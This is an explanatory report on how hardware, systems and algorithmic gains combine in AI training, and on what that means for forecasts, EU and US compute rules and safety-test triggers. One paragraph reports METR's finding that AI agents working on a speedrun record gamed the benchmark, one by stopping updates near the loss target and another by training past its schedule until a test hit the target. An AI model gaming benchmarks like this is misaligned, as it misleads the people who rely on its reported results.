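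In the main division of MLPerf Training, entrants train a prescribed model to a prescribed quality. They can change little about the training recipe, but they can use any hardware and write their own software. Comparing entries that used the same chips therefore comes close to isolating systems gains. NVIDIA's 2024 entry for GPT-3 on 512 H100s was 27% faster than its entry a year earlier. The H100 was still fairly new in 2023, so its software probably had more room to improve then than it does now.

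The speedrun now has a separate track for optimizers. According to Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing for AI research, contestants on this track can change only the optimizer and compete to reduce the number of training steps. In May 2026, the company's AI agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. Counting steps ignores throughput, so a slow optimizer that needs fewer steps can set a record without saving any time.

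### From 124 million parameters to frontier models

The speedrun uses eight chips in one machine and a model that fits easily in each chip's memory. It therefore provides little evidence about the systems work that large runs depend on, such as splitting matrices across machines, filling pipelines or avoiding recomputation. Gundlach argues that FlashAttention and better parallelization mainly make it possible to train otherwise impractical models, a benefit the speedrun can't measure because its model is small and fixed.

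Throughput gains can also depend on model size. On the H100, NVIDIA measured speedups from 8-bit training of 1.30× for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and 1.53× for one with 405 billion. The big matrix multiplications that benefit most take up more of the training time in larger models. The speedrun's 1.08× gain from an 8-bit output layer, which also includes recipe changes, is a poor guide to the speedup from 8-bit training in a frontier run.

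The speedrun starts with a transformer, so its recipe improvements leave out the largest scale-dependent gains. Gundlach finds no speedrun innovation that is clearly scale-dependent. The gains look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model, and Jordan expects some of the tricks not to carry over to larger models.

The contest may even overstate progress at its own scale. Extending its average rate to 2019–2023 gives a gain of 6.77×, while experiments by Gundlach and colleagues predict 2.85× for the same period. Gundlach suspects that over-tuning to the benchmark explains some of the difference, but also thinks the experiments missed some real innovations.

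METR saw such tuning when it set AI agents to work on the 78th record. One agent's solution stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target. Another kept training past the end of its schedule until a test happened to reach the target. The speedrun's maintainer would have rejected both as brittle, but judged that 50 to 60% of the speed-up from the two best agents was worth keeping.

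Other ideas from the contest have worked at much larger scale. Developers of the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, which first appeared in the speedrun's third record.

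## What does the split change in forecasts and in rules based on compute?

Forecasts of AI progress often multiply a hardware trend by a software trend, so a gain counted in both makes the forecast too high. Rules based on compute usually measure either chips or operations, so they miss some gains.

### A forecast with two growth rates

The economic model *GATE* multiplies H, the operations per year that a dollar of new hardware buys, by software efficiency S, which starts at 1 in early 2025. One effective operation per year therefore costs

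1 / (H × S)

H initially grows at a continuous rate of 27.5% a year and S at 70%, which compound to factors of 1.32 and 2.01 over a year. A dollar spent on new chips then buys 2.65 times as much effective compute as a year earlier, and software accounts for 72% of that gain on a log scale.

GATE's estimate of S largely excludes throughput gains because it draws on studies that mostly count FLOPs. A forecaster who replaced the 70% with a rate taken from training times or costs would count systems gains and lower precision twice, once in S and once in the hardware term. If those gains were 10% a year, the forecast of effective compute would be 1.1^10 = 2.6 times too high after ten years. With effective compute growing 2.65× a year, the model would reach the ten-year level about a year too early. If spending also grew 3.5× a year, the error would shrink to about five months, so double counting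 shifts the forecast date most when investment slows.

GATE's hardware term, H, already includes gains from lower precision. H starts from a 16-bit figure of 10^18, but its ceiling of 10^23 rests on an estimate that chips of the present type could reach 5 × 10^15 operations per joule in 4-bit arithmetic. GATE's appendix puts the 16-bit limit 16 times lower, so without the move to 4-bit, H could grow about 6,000-fold instead of 100,000-fold. Adding the benefit of 4-bit training to S would count it twice. However, GATE doesn't subtract the extra FLOPs a model needs when lower precision hurts learning.

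### Which gains can run out

GATE slows each trend as it approaches its ceiling by multiplying the growth rate by the fraction of the log-scale distance to the ceiling that remains. With a ceiling of 10,000 for S, software growth falls from 70% to 35% a year by the time S reaches 100.

The ceiling for software is little more than a guess. One of GATE's arguments uses a theoretical result on the smallest network that could fit the ImageNet images smoothly. It suggests about 40,000 parameters and 400,000 pieces of image, or 10^11 training FLOPs, against 4 × 10^21 for a leading image classifier. Another argument compares the 10^24 operations a human brain may perform in 30 years with an estimate of 10^36 FLOPs for training human-level AI. These suggest room for improvements of 10^10 and 10^12, but GATE's default is only 10^4, with a range from 50 to 10^8. (The text explaining the default gives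 10^5.)

The guess about the ceiling on software progress affects forecasts long before software reaches it. If the underlying growth rate stayed at 70%, software would improve 26× in ten years with a ceiling of 50, 135× with the default ceiling, 338× with a ceiling of 10^8, and about 1,100× with no ceiling.

| Source of gains | Room left | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 2.5×, starting from 40% | It can't exceed 100% |
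| Bits per number | 4×, from 4 bits to 1, if speed rises in proportion | A number needs at least one bit, and learning suffers earlier |
| Chips at fixed precision | about 6,000× per dollar in *GATE* | Energy use of present chip technology |
| FLOP efficiency | unknown; 50× to 10^8× in *GATE* | No agreed theoretical minimum |

### If the supply of chips stopped

Sanderson and colleagues ask whether language models would keep improving if computing power stopped growing. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at high compute. They estimated gains from published results, then tested five of the techniques one at a time by counting the steps each model needed to match an unmodified baseline:

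| Technique | Class | Published results | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
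| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |

Multi-query attention lets the heads share keys and values, which mainly makes a trained model faster to run. FlashAttention's gain stays near 1× because it shortens training time without reducing the number of training steps. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress would continue if compute were frozen, but that the largest advances have depended on compute.

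The experiments weakly support the two classes, because the larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one. The figures for sparse attention also conflict. With sparse attention, the larger model's best loss was 3.418, below the baseline's 3.542, so the gain under the stated definition should be at least 1×, not the reported 0.96×.

Under a freeze, developers would keep their existing compute-dependent gains. A developer already training at 10^25 FLOPs would keep the full benefit of the transformer at that scale, but that benefit would no longer grow through larger runs. A newly invented scale-dependent method could still help, but only by as much as it helps at the frozen scale.

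Systems gains could continue only until utilization reached its ceiling, because there would be no faster chips to optimize for. Lower precision would help only on chips that already have circuits for it. Developers could also pool their chips or train for longer, so the largest runs might keep growing for a time even with a fixed number of chips.

A complete halt in supply would be harsher, because chips fail. At GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year, software would have to improve by 1 / 0.7 = 1.43× a year just to keep effective compute level. Whether it could depends on which estimate of software progress applies:

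| Software progress | Gain per year | Effective compute after a year without new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that don't depend on scale, from Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown for 2012–2023 | 1.09× | 0.76× |
| Recipes and data at fixed compute, from the September 2026 experiment | 1.57× | 1.10× |
| *GATE*'s starting rate | 2.01× | 1.41× |

The middle row is probably the best guide, since it includes better data and comes from experiments that held compute fixed, though only up to 10^19 FLOPs. It suggests slow growth. The 30% figure may be too pessimistic because it comes from failures in one 2010s supercomputer, whose replacement chips lasted much longer than the originals.

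### Could automated research make up for missing chips?

The same question arises in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software and the better systems then improve it faster. In models of this loop, the outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

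In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho argues that these estimates contain two errors. They use a software efficiency gain of 3× a year, while Ho's best guess is now 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. They also attribute the entire gain to research, although some of it came from training larger models with methods that work better at scale.

In the simplest version of the model, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both in logarithms. Raising the estimate of efficiency growth from 3× to 10× would then multiply r by log 10 / log 3 = 2.1. Forethought's figures imply that nearly half of the measured gain needed more compute, and removing half would return r almost to its original value. Both inputs are so uncertain that the two corrections could easily fail to cancel.

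Researchers also need larger runs to test ideas. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small models but disappoint in large ones. Automated researchers could propose far more ideas, but they would still need chips to find out which ones work at scale.

Such researchers might get around this limit by finding methods whose benefit grows much faster with scale, or a great many improvements that help at any scale. Ho thinks both are hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found them. Better data is a more promising route. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do. After looking into the matter, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before but doesn't rule it out, and gives about a 15%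 chance to a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

### How the EU counts operations

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, toward the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. A 4-bit multiplication therefore counts as much as a 32-bit one.

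If every operation counts equally, training in a lower-precision format can push a model over the threshold even though the model is no better and costs less to train. Suppose a model needs 9 × 10^24 FLOPs in 16-bit. If training in 4-bit takes 13% more FLOPs to reach the same loss, as the figures for Nemotron 3 Ultra roughly suggest, the count rises to 1.02 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. Weighting operations by their bits would instead cut the count to about 2.5 × 10^24, so a developer could get under the threshold by changing the number format. Equal counting is safer for a regulator because changing the format barely affects what the model can do.

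The compute total for systemic risk includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic text that isn't public, even text the developer later discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. But the European Commission lets developers leave out experiments done only for research and the training of a larger model whose outputs the new one learns from. Distillation and research can therefore lower the final model's total while much of the compute used to develop it goes uncounted.

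A fixed compute threshold gets cheaper to reach as throughput improves. At 40% utilization, 10^25 FLOPs take about 7 million H100-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour, and 8-bit training at 1.5 times the speed would cut that to about $9 million. If the compute needed for a given level of performance also falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, performance that took 10^25 FLOPs in 2023 would take about 5 × 10^23 in 2026.

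*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. France and Germany had already pushed to raise it, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Raising it would spare developers who cross it only because chips got cheaper, but it would also leave out more of the capable models that efficient training methods make possible. The Commission can change the number without a new law, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. The Commission had not committed to a change by April.

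The count now has financial consequences because the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since August 2026, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so training efficiently enough to stay below it doesn't guarantee an exemption.

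### One chip under two rules

US export controls apply to chips instead of trained models. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out a rule that replaced the earlier criteria for advanced chips with simpler ones. They rely on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

The TPP calculation uses the dense peak and the format that gives the highest result. The 2023 rule's main limit was a TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for chips with high performance for their area. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, checked in August 2026, applicants for a licence to export AI chips must add up the TPP of every chip in each export item.

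For a single H100, the American and European measures respond differently to a change of precision:

| H100 | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Dense peak (teraFLOP/s) | 989 | 1,979 |
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| Assumed utilization | 40% | 30% |
| FLOPs in a year of training, by the EU method | 1.25 × 10^22 | 1.87 × 10^22 |
| Chips needed to reach 10^25 FLOPs in a year | 800 | 530 |

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves it unchanged, even though the chip performs 1.5 times as many countable operations in a year. TPP therefore does not reflect an ordinary precision gain. For example, two chips with a TPP of 4,700 might both deliver 294 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit, but if only one also supports 8-bit, that chip could train a model 1.5 times as fast. The B300 is an exception. Its TPP is 36,000 in 16-bit and 54,000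 in 4-bit, because its 4-bit peak is six times its 16-bit peak rather than four times.

TPP uses peak throughput, so it also misses systems gains. If engineers raise utilization from 40% to 50%, the chips a country already has do 25% more useful work with the same total TPP. TPP also misses improvements in training methods. Sanderson and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million H800-hours to train and performed about as well as or better than the largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 30.8 million H100-hours. The 11-fold difference in chip-hours is close to the difference in FLOPs, about 3.3 × 10^24 against 3.8 × 10^25, so nearly all of it came from needing fewer operations. The models also differ in data and design, so the comparison is a poor measure of any one technique, but it does show how much progress can remain possible under a limit on chips.

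### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

AI companies' early safety frameworks were meant to account for both kinds of gain. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute. OpenAI's framework from the same year called for them after every twofold rise, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for every sixfold rise. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so these thresholds may no longer apply.

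With such a trigger, accounting errors change when testing happens. Suppose a developer doubles its chips, speeds up training 1.5 times by switching to 8-bit, and finds a recipe that needs 1.3 times fewer FLOPs. For a run of the same length, effective compute rises 2 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 3.9×, just short of a fourfold trigger. Counting the 8-bit switch twice would give 5.9× and cause the test to happen too early. Leaving it out would give 2.6× and might delay the next test until effective compute had risen about sixfold.

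Improvements after pretraining are harder to include. Epoch AI's newsletter cites an informal estimate from Anthropic's policy that they amount to 3× a year, but Anthropic gave no reasoning for the number. At that rate, they alone would reach a factor of 4 in about 15 months. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore also required tests every three months, regardless of how much compute had been used.

That policy proposed tracking effective compute through measured capabilities, such as the loss on a fixed set of text. A developer could then infer the total gain from that measurement instead of multiplying the separate gains.

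### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of capability limits and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

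A perplexity limit would apply to an outcome instead of an input. Better chips, faster kernels, lower precision and better training recipes would bring a developer closer to the limit to the extent that they lower the loss, and nobody would have to classify each gain as throughput or efficiency. The limit would also cover an efficient model that stays below a FLOP threshold. The speed of progress matters too, since METR calculates from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding four years.

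The measurement would have to be very precise, because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, a 1% reduction in loss corresponds to about 22% more compute, and a 10% reduction to about eight times as much. Companies would also have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data, and correct for different ways of splitting it into tokens.

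Jared Kaplan, who led that 2020 work and is now at Anthropic, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers or actions. That can make a model much better at coding or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text. This objection is serious for a safety limit, because a company could stop at the agreed perplexity and keep adding dangerous abilities, so direct tests of those abilities would still be necessary.
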